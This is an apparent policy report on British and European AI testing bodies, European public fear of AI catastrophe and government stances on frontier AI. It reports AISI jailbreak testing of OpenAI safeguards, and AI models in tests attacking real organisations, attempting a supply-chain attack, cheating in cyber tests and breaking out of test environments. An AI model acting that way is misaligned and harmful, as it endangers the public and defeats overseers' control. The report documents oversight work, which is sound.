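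AISI tests models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, for signs that they would evade human control, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and found ways around the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). It publishes general trends, research papers, free testing software and some results for named models. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including American ones, use Inspect, its software for running tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

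The best-documented case of a developer changing something because of AISI began in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers much more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse;
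- versions of the models without some of their usual refusals;
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse;
- the option of switching off single layers of protection to test the others.

AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get around the safeguards for almost any harmful question. When it found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI tried again. The two met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, OpenAI retrained some of its filters, changed how it enforced its policies, and closed gaps in the product's configuration that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

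This is OpenAI's own account, and both sides benefit from presenting the work as a success. But it describes specific faults and fixes, and NIST, the American standards agency, also credits the joint British and American work with specific improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The American testing body, CAISI, rather than its British counterpart, was responsible for one often-cited result. It found flaws that could have let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

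In this case, AISI made a planned product safer against misuse, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed a release, set a limit on acceptable risk or affected how OpenAI trained the model. AISI may have more effect on earlier decisions when developers involve it earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company has given CAISI and AISI access at several stages of development.

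The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious accident during a routine cyber test in 2026, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The Commission is now looking into similar incidents in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI disclosed its incident and tightened its security. It also examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. A public body that handles dangerous models with their safeguards removed needs containment at least as good as a developer's, and a developer could reasonably ask about that containment before sharing its next model.

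### What happened when access stopped?

AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and three events in 2026 showed the consequences.

According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an American executive order in June provided for a voluntary scheme to let the US government see the most capable models before any other trusted partner. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, and did not explain why. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that this was a first for a major model and that comparable American organisations did get access.

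Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

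Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. That is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer. AISI kept working during the interruption and published results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But once a model is public, testing can no longer keep a dangerous version from reaching users.

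The public cannot easily tell how often AISI gets early access. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided it for their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Secrecy may make companies more willing to cooperate. It also shields companies that refuse access from public embarrassment, one of the few penalties available under a voluntary system.

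### France, Germany and Spain

No other European country has a testing body of comparable size.

| Body | Start | Form | Power to demand a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | November 2023 | Research organisation inside a ministry | No |
| AESIA (Spain) | 2024 | Regulator | No, because the Commission supervises these models |
| AI Office (EU) | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Yes |
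| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | Partnership of existing public bodies | No |
| DE-AISI (Germany) | August 2026 | Virtual institute inside two existing authorities | No |

France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, shortly before it hosted the Paris AI summit. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry oversee the institute, which has no separate legal existence. It coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. Using existing bodies gave France experienced staff quickly, but those staff also have other jobs. Inria has worked with AISI since February 2024. No public account shows a frontier developer changing a model because of INESIA.

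*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the country had endorsed an international commitment to support such institutes. It works from Berlin with staff from the cybersecurity office, BSI, and the Federal Network Agency. The government plans to expand it but has not settled its scope, legal form or permanent location. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, which would be close to AISI's budget.

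Pralle and colleagues see a problem in placing the institute at the Federal Network Agency, which is also the centre of Germany's enforcement of the AI Act. A developer might fear that anything it shared voluntarily with the institute could reach the agency, which could then ask the Commission to use its powers. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. Until the institute is ready, they write, Germany depends heavily on what foreign partners are willing to share.

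Spain's AESIA, in A Coruña, has a different job, which is to supervise AI systems under the AI Act.

### Can public bodies hire the people they need?

AI companies pay more than governments can. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll firm's finding that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 per cent since 2023. Competing for staff is even harder in Germany, where federally funded bodies normally can't pay staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues recommend setting the institute up as a state-owned company, with an exemption from this rule like the one parliament gave the federal innovation agency SPRIND in 2023.

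Britain has managed the problem at a small scale. AISI pays less than the private sector but more than the rest of the civil service, and its chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director have all worked at leading AI developers or led teams there. Some specialists will accept lower pay for access to several companies' models and direct contact with ministers. It is less clear how long they stay, and a tester who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to test its models leniently. Public bodies could reduce that risk by requiring staff to wait before joining a company they have tested, though this would make recruitment harder.

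### Advice to regulators and governments

Researchers can also influence developers through the people who write and enforce the rules. In the clearest European case, academics from Vienna and Oxford helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

The AI Act also gives researchers a permanent role through its scientific panel, for which the Commission can appoint up to 60 independent experts. Under Article 68, they help the AI Office develop testing methods, advise it on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and warn it about dangers. A formal warning, called a "qualified alert", must explain why the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but it cannot order the Commission to investigate.

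The panel's members must be independent of AI providers, which protects its credibility but excludes many of the people who know most about unreleased models. The panel will therefore often depend on published research, leaks or documents that the AI Office has obtained. No alert from the panel appears to have become public.

AISI's advice can reach the top of the British government within a day. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the directors warn that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), they also said that current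 safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham responded by calling for international action. The letter was influential partly because AISI had tested the models itself, which is a good reason for a government to fund testing even when developers ignore the results.

The International AI Safety Report does similar work for many governments at once. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is Canadian, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. Europe contributed mainly by starting and organising the report, and European researchers also helped write it. It summarises evidence without recommending policies, which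 makes it easier for governments that disagree to accept. There is no documented case of a developer changing a model because of it.

### Would a legal right to test work better?

Britain could respond to AISI's lost access with a law that requires developers to submit models before selling them there. Such a law would have helped in September, when the White House made a request rather than a binding order, because a company with a legal duty to the British government would have had a good reason to decline. It would have been much weaker against a binding order like the one of June 2026, because the company would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

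Compulsion might also produce less useful access. Although a law can make OpenAI hand over a model and documents, it cannot easily make the company's engineers meet the testers every week, build special configurations for them and explain which safeguards they are worried about. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) favours cooperation, saying that the institute wants to contribute to common standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

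Testers who depend on companies' cooperation may avoid offending them. AISI has published unflattering results, including those on GPT-6 Astra, and it reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests, but outsiders cannot see what it has chosen not to publish. A modest law could require developers to state publicly whether they gave AISI access before each major release, for how long, and what they changed afterwards. This would show the public when a developer had refused access, without changing how AISI and developers work together.

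The EU, by contrast, has legal powers over models but less experience of testing them. The Commission can use outside experts for its evaluations, so it could draw on universities, private evaluators or national institutes. If it appointed AISI or the German institute, however, developers might stop telling those bodies anything they did not want the Commission to know. University groups and private evaluators do not have as much privileged access to lose, so they are the safer choice for compulsory tests.

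## How do European publics differ in their fear of AI catastrophe?

European governments answer to voters when they fund testing bodies, enforce the AI Act or risk a trade dispute with the United States. Most Europeans want governments to regulate AI, and people in Britain and France are more pessimistic about AI than people in Spain or Romania. The share of people who expect an AI catastrophe is much harder to compare across countries, because few international surveys cover the subject.

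Polls about "fear of AI" can measure three different attitudes:

- general unease, such as a feeling that AI is bad for society;
- support for regulation;
- belief that AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

Someone can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A nurse in Seville might like the chatbot she uses at work and want strict rules for it without ever having thought about extinction.

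### How uneasy are Europeans about AI?

The polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025 and found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than people in the others. In Britain, 25 per cent had a positive view of AI and 38 to 39 per cent a negative one, according to YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. In Spain, 37 per cent were positive and 21 per cent negative. The other continental countries surveyed were Denmark, France, Germany and Italy.

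The pollster Mandate found a similar gap in 2026, when it surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Social Europe reports that 46 per cent of Britons and 50 per cent of Americans said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe.

The divide is less clear in other surveys. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, ten of them European, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Interviewers questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* uses Pew's data to argue that English-speaking countries are among the most concerned. But Pew found that about half of Italians and Greeks were also mainly concerned,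 the same level as Americans.

Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026, including France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany.

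Italy shows how much a country's position depends on the question. It was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, but in YouGov's August survey more Italians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks than thought the opposite. These results are compatible because someone can worry about AI in daily life and still expect it to do more good than harm.

### Do Europeans want regulation?

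In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether governments should put effective rules first, at the cost of slower progress in AI, or let companies develop the technology freely under lighter regulation. Depending on the country, 55 to 73 per cent chose regulation and 11 to 20 per cent chose free development.

A YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues reports answers to the same question from other countries, using surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries from August to December 2025. Support for regulation was highest in Great Britain, where 78 per cent favoured it and only 8 per cent preferred free development. Support was lowest in Romania, at 55 per cent, followed by Germany, at 59 per cent.

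Support for regulation is a poor measure of fear. Spaniards were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, but 73 per cent of them put regulation first. Romanians were almost as optimistic and gave regulation the least support. People may also have had different rules in mind. Someone who wants a ban on fake nude images and someone who wants limits on dangerous models would both choose regulation.

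A question about Donald Trump is more relevant to European leverage. YouGov asked whether the EU or the respondent's own country should enforce its rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Trump, or take a softer approach to improve relations. More people chose enforcement in every country, although in Romania the margin was only 43 to 29 per cent. English and colleagues think Trump's unpopularity explains a good part of this. The question also did not mention a specific consequence, such as a 30 per cent tariff or the loss of American AI models, and support could fall if people faced one.

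The table below gives the main results by country. Each column reports one question, so figures can be compared within a column but not across columns. The column on neutral answers comes from Mandate, and the others come from YouGov.

| Country | Expected effect of AI on society (per cent positive minus per cent negative) | Benefits outweigh risks / risks outweigh benefits (per cent) | Regulation before free development (per cent) | Enforce technology rules despite Trump (per cent) | Neutral or "don't know" about AI's merits (per cent) |
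|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −23 | 28 / 31 | 78 | 75 | – |
| Denmark | – | 42 / 14 | – | – | – |
| France | −13 | 31 / 27 | 55–73 | 53 | 44 |
| Germany | −5 | 35 / 24 | 59 | 64 | 41 |
| Hungary | – | – | – | – | 45 |
| Italy | +3 | 36 / 22 | 55–73 | 53 | 45 |
| Netherlands | +2 | – | 55–73 | 68 | – |
| Poland | +1 | – | 55–73 | – | 43 |
| Romania | +17 | – | 55 | 43 | – |
| Spain | +20 | 49 / 18 | 73 | 65 | – |

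A dash marks a missing figure. On regulation, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland fell between Romania and Spain.

### How many expect a catastrophe?

Two recent international surveys asked directly about extinction, and at first sight their results are very different.

In August 2025, YouGov gave people in nine countries a list of possible dangers. In the American version, it asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Only 9 to 16 per cent in each country chose "robots / artificial intelligence", while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. On average, the share choosing AI was one percentage point lower than the share choosing the bees dying out.

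In September 2026 Public First polled people in six Western countries for Politico about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that 62.3 per cent of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The share was clearly lower only in Germany and Spain. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that month that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, so the American figure was probably similar to the French one.

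Question wording explains much of the gap between the two surveys. Suppose Marta believes that nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century, climate change 4 per cent, a pandemic 3 per cent and AI 2 per cent. She would leave AI out of her three choices for YouGov. But she might well tell Public First that the risk from AI is moderate, because a 2 per cent chance of everyone dying is substantial. The same beliefs would therefore put her among those who fear an AI apocalypse in Public First's headline result but not in YouGov's.

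The YouGov result shows only that few people rank AI among the three most likely causes, so English and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that people seem unlikely to see AI as an existential threat. Public First's result has the opposite weakness, because "moderate" can mean one chance in a thousand to one person and one in five to another.

Opinion may also have changed in the 13 months between the surveys. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI. Separating the effect of those warnings from the effect of the wording would require asking the same question before and after the warnings.

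British polls allow a better comparison over time. In 2016, 5 per cent of Britons chose AI from YouGov's list of extinction causes. The share rose sharply around the release of ChatGPT, reaching about 17 per cent by 2023 after a 10-point jump that YouGov reported in *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023). It then changed little until at least August 2025, when it was no higher than 16 per cent, even though many more people were using AI.

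Fewer people name AI in answer to an open question than choose it from a list. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. AI was named by 9 per cent, about half the share that had chosen it from YouGov's list. People given a list are reminded of dangers they might not have thought of themselves. The two samples also came from different online panels, and only Rethink Priorities set a limit of 100 years, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

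In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Questions about concern mix up how likely people think a disaster is with how bad it would be, as a comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out. A parent may be very concerned about a child drowning on holiday without thinking it likely. YouGov's daily question of 10 September 2026 partly avoids this problem by asking Britons whether AI ending all human life is a realistic prospect, though a person can think something realistic and still very improbable.

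Belief that AI could cause human extinction may vary less between countries than general unease about AI does. In YouGov's nine-country survey, no two countries were more than seven points apart on AI as a cause of extinction, while Spain and Britain were 21 points apart on whether AI's benefits would outweigh its risks. But countries have less room to differ on a question to which few people answer yes, and Public First did find clear differences in 2026, so it is reasonable to think that Germans and Spaniards are less worried about extinction than the French. The evidence does not yet support a ranking of the rest of Europe.

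Surveys also provide little evidence about which catastrophe people have in mind. Many respondents to Public First's 15-country survey said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. Fewer people seem to worry about biological weapons, one of the dangers that developers must assess under the EU's Code of Practice. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risks, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents expected AI to help most with biosecurity and pandemic prevention, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. They may have been thinking of faster vaccine development, but AI could speed that up and also help someone make a virus.

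### What do AI researchers worry about?

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers 3,718 answers, which Karanam and her colleagues sorted into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, with similar shares in universities and industry.

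The answers support Karanam's conclusion that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but they do not show that only 3 per cent consider it possible or serious. Researchers were asked for their biggest worry, so one who feared both mass unemployment and extinction might have mentioned only unemployment. People also tend to name problems they can already see, and misinformation is easier to observe than a future loss of control.

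The figure is also lower because related answers were put in separate categories. Aligning AI with human values or controlling it accounted for 4 per cent of answers, and people losing their power to act accounted for 1 per cent. Together with existential risk, these make up 8.4 per cent, if no answer was counted in more than one category. Some answers about malicious use could also refer to mass-casualty weapons, although the example Karanam gives explicitly dismisses the danger of a rogue superintelligence.

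AI researchers seem more worried when asked for a probability. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond to Grace's survey, and expertise in machine learning does not make someone good at predicting extinction. Neither result is specific to researchers in Europe.

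### Why do countries differ?

Job fears are the best-supported explanation for general unease. In YouGov's August survey, 66 per cent of Britons expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, tied with Australia for the highest share. Negative answers about AI's effect on job security so far exceeded positive ones by 56 points in Britain, while positive answers led by 6 points in Italy and 10 in Spain. In the English-speaking countries, 33 to 36 per cent of workers worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 21 to 28 per cent on the continent.

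Even so, most workers in all nine countries were not worried about their current jobs, and the English-speaking countries did not stand out on that question. People who dislike AI for other reasons may also expect it to be bad for jobs, so job fears could partly result from general unease. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes YouGov data from more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. Opinion on AI and job security divided along similar social lines in each country. That suggests common economic interests within countries, but does not explain why one country is more negative overall than another.

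There is no good evidence that job fears explain the belief that AI could cause human extinction. The surveys with detailed questions on jobs do not report whether the people who fear for their jobs also expect a catastrophe.

English-language media are a plausible influence on these fears, since most leading developers and many of their best-known critics communicate in English. The pattern in the YouGov and Mandate surveys fits this idea. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) also finds distrust of AI brands concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. But the Dutch, who read and watch a lot in English, are roughly neutral about AI's effect on society, while the French are clearly negative. None of these surveys measured how much English-language coverage people had seen. A better test would compare Dutch people who follow British and American news with otherwise similar people who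 do not.

Social Europe suggests two other reasons for the difference between the continent and the English-speaking countries: Europe is not leading the development of frontier AI, and the job losses that people attribute to AI have not begun there. It also mentions data centres. In the Mandate survey, 63 per cent of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the figures in European countries were between a third and a half of that. These explanations fit the United States better than Britain, which has a smaller AI industry but is almost as negative.

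Trust in government is a weak explanation for the differences within Europe. According to Stanford HAI, people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical. But these regions also differ in wealth, economic growth and other ways. Pew found that people's trust in the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI closely follows their general opinion of each, so their answers may reflect their politics as much as their views on AI. Low trust does not necessarily reduce support for regulation. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of earlier surveys, found broad support for regulating AI but low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to do it.

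Many continental Europeans are undecided, which lowers the share who call AI harmful. In the Mandate survey, 41 to 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. Social Europe takes this to mean that, unlike Britons and Americans, they have yet to make up their minds. The YouGov survey gives that reading less support, because 33 to 40 per cent of people were neither positive nor negative in each of the nine countries, including the English-speaking ones. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), based on a survey in April 2026, also found many Britons unsure. A neutral answer differs from "don't know", because someone who sees both large benefits and large dangers may choose the middle option after much thought.

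It is also unclear whether using AI makes people less afraid of it. In the Mandate survey, 65 per cent of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 37 per cent of Britons, and Spaniards had a better opinion of AI. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a worldwide Gallup study that found the opposite pattern, in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users were more afraid for the future. Wealth could explain that result, since people in poorer countries may hope to gain more from AI and have fewer office jobs to lose.

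Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In the Netherlands, 42 per cent of men expected AI to help the economy, compared with 22 per cent of women. Men were more positive than women in every country Mandate surveyed. A poll that included too many men would make a country look more enthusiastic than it is.

### Does concern become political pressure?

People who worry about AI do not necessarily vote or protest because of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. In their account, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. The paper appeared before the warnings of September 2026, which received far more attention, so a lasting movement may still develop.

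According to Social Europe, too, few people base their vote on AI, although those who care about it feel strongly. A politician who wants the EU to enforce its rules on frontier models can probably count on public approval in most of Europe. That approval may be less useful in a dispute with Washington, because car workers worried about tariffs have a more immediate reason to contact their member of parliament than voters worried about extinction do.

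## How do European governments and politicians differ on catastrophic AI risk?

Successive British governments have warned of catastrophic AI risk since 2023, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI. France and Germany have binding rules through the EU, although both tried to weaken them before they passed. French leaders have recently begun to warn of losing control of AI, while Germany's best-documented concerns are industry and cybersecurity.

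### Britain's turn from extinction to security

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this, since some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act because the consequences would be so serious and many of the developers themselves were giving the warnings.

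Sunak concluded that the state should test models itself instead of leaving companies to mark "their own homework". But he decided against new laws, asking how anyone could write sensible ones for a technology they did not yet fully understand. The AI Safety Institute, which he announced in the same speech, therefore began without legal powers over developers.

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it then put off the bill. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. Kyle said the institute's work would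 not change, but it would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech, which worried several experts, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Defence ministries and the police are used to looking for someone who wants to do harm, so weapons and cyberattacks fit easily into their work. Loss of control may involve no such person. A government that treats AI only as a security problem could prepare well for terrorists who use chatbots but overlook a model that its own developer cannot stop. However, the institute kept studying loss of control, so the change affected the government's language more than its research.

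Ministers also continued to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when members of parliament asked about it. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd answered that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The following month the government told the House of Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the institute's findings (Westminster Brief).

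### The campaign for a British law on superintelligence

Most of the pressure for a law has come from ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns that AI could cause human extinction. In December 2024 it began contacting members of both houses of the UK parliament and briefing them individually. By 5 May 2026 it reported that 125 of them had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is fewer than one in ten members, but they come from several parties and include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne.

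ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security. Someone can sign it without supporting a ban, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that the group's detailed proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in parliament, said that success would also include serious investment in Britain's own AI (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

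Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted in September 2026. The bill would ban AI systems able to cause serious damage to British security by evading or overpowering the authorities, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Developers who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that no country could use a superintelligent system as a weapon, because it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

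That argument answers the objection that a ban would hand the technology to China, but only if other governments also believe that nobody could control it. A government that expects its own engineers to control it still has a reason to race. The bill also has to define a system that does not exist yet, so it covers "precursors" too. A court might have to decide whether an ordinary improvement to a model counts as one. In the UK, the law would matter most to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but could move research abroad.

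The UK government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to MLex's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he gave no date for a decision. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

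### What changed in Britain in late 2026?

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, gave his AI minister a place at Cabinet meetings. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that hours earlier President Trump had told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

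On 13 October the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe the safety concerns that led them to leave, then questioned current staff from four developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British policy. The government cannot demand a model before release, require developers to report incidents or stop a dangerous deployment, and it has not defined how much risk is acceptable. The committee includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, which suggests that the main disagreement in Britain is not between the parties.

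Burnham went further on 30 November, the day after the AI Security Institute wrote to him. He said that AI able to build better AI without people would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for international agreement on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. According to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories and that some people in those companies had asked governments to intervene.

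He warned about loss of control, which the 2025 announcement had left out, but he also raised security threats. He said Britain's cybersecurity centre had recorded more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A government can improve its defences against those attacks, but it has no comparable defence against a system that nobody can oversee, which may be why he sought an international agreement.

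### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

EU lawmakers and governments disagreed about where to place legal duties. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers of all "foundation models" (then the usual term for general-purpose models) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency from July, sought a compromise with stricter duties only for the most capable models.

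In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for the models themselves. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about each model's abilities and limits, but would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people applied AI, and that untested rules would hold back European companies. France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, had campaigned against strict rules.

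Their argument works well for some risks. If a hospital uses a chatbot to decide which patients to treat first, the regulator can check how that hospital uses it, and the same model may be harmless in a travel agency. But a model that can help design a virus has that ability wherever it is deployed, and someone who wants a virus can use the model directly. Only the developer can test for that ability before release. The Parliament therefore had the better argument on catastrophic risk, even though the duties it proposed covered far more models than necessary.

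Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The final AI Act kept binding duties for the models themselves, backed by fines. The three governments kept codes as the main way to fill in the details and secured a high compute threshold. The Act also exempted developers that publish their models' weights from some of the paperwork, unless their models carried systemic risk.

The Act also kept an unusually direct description of catastrophic dangers. Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. His government's objection changed the law, but France still voted for it when all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024.

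### France: sovereignty first, then loss of control

French policy has long treated AI mainly as a matter of industry and independence. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission recommended spending about €5 billion a year for five years to make France a leading AI power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment, most of it private.

The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models strengthened this view. Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, he urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together (Newsday, 2026). He was also looking for a way for Europeans to use the models through trusted partners (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around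 Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

Many French politicians and advisers concluded that France needed its own AI. A government advisory council argued for greater European autonomy in *Dependance Day ?* (2026). One deputy told the Assemblée nationale that AI was no longer a market but a weapon, and dismissed Washington's security concerns as cover for a strategy of domination. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, compared developing French AI to de Gaulle's 1958 decision to build a nuclear bomb. The nuclear precedent also shows how independence can delay restraint, because France did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

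French ministers began to speak more about the dangers of AI after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026, summoned the two companies' chief executives to a meeting on AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave the breakouts as the reason in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every such case.

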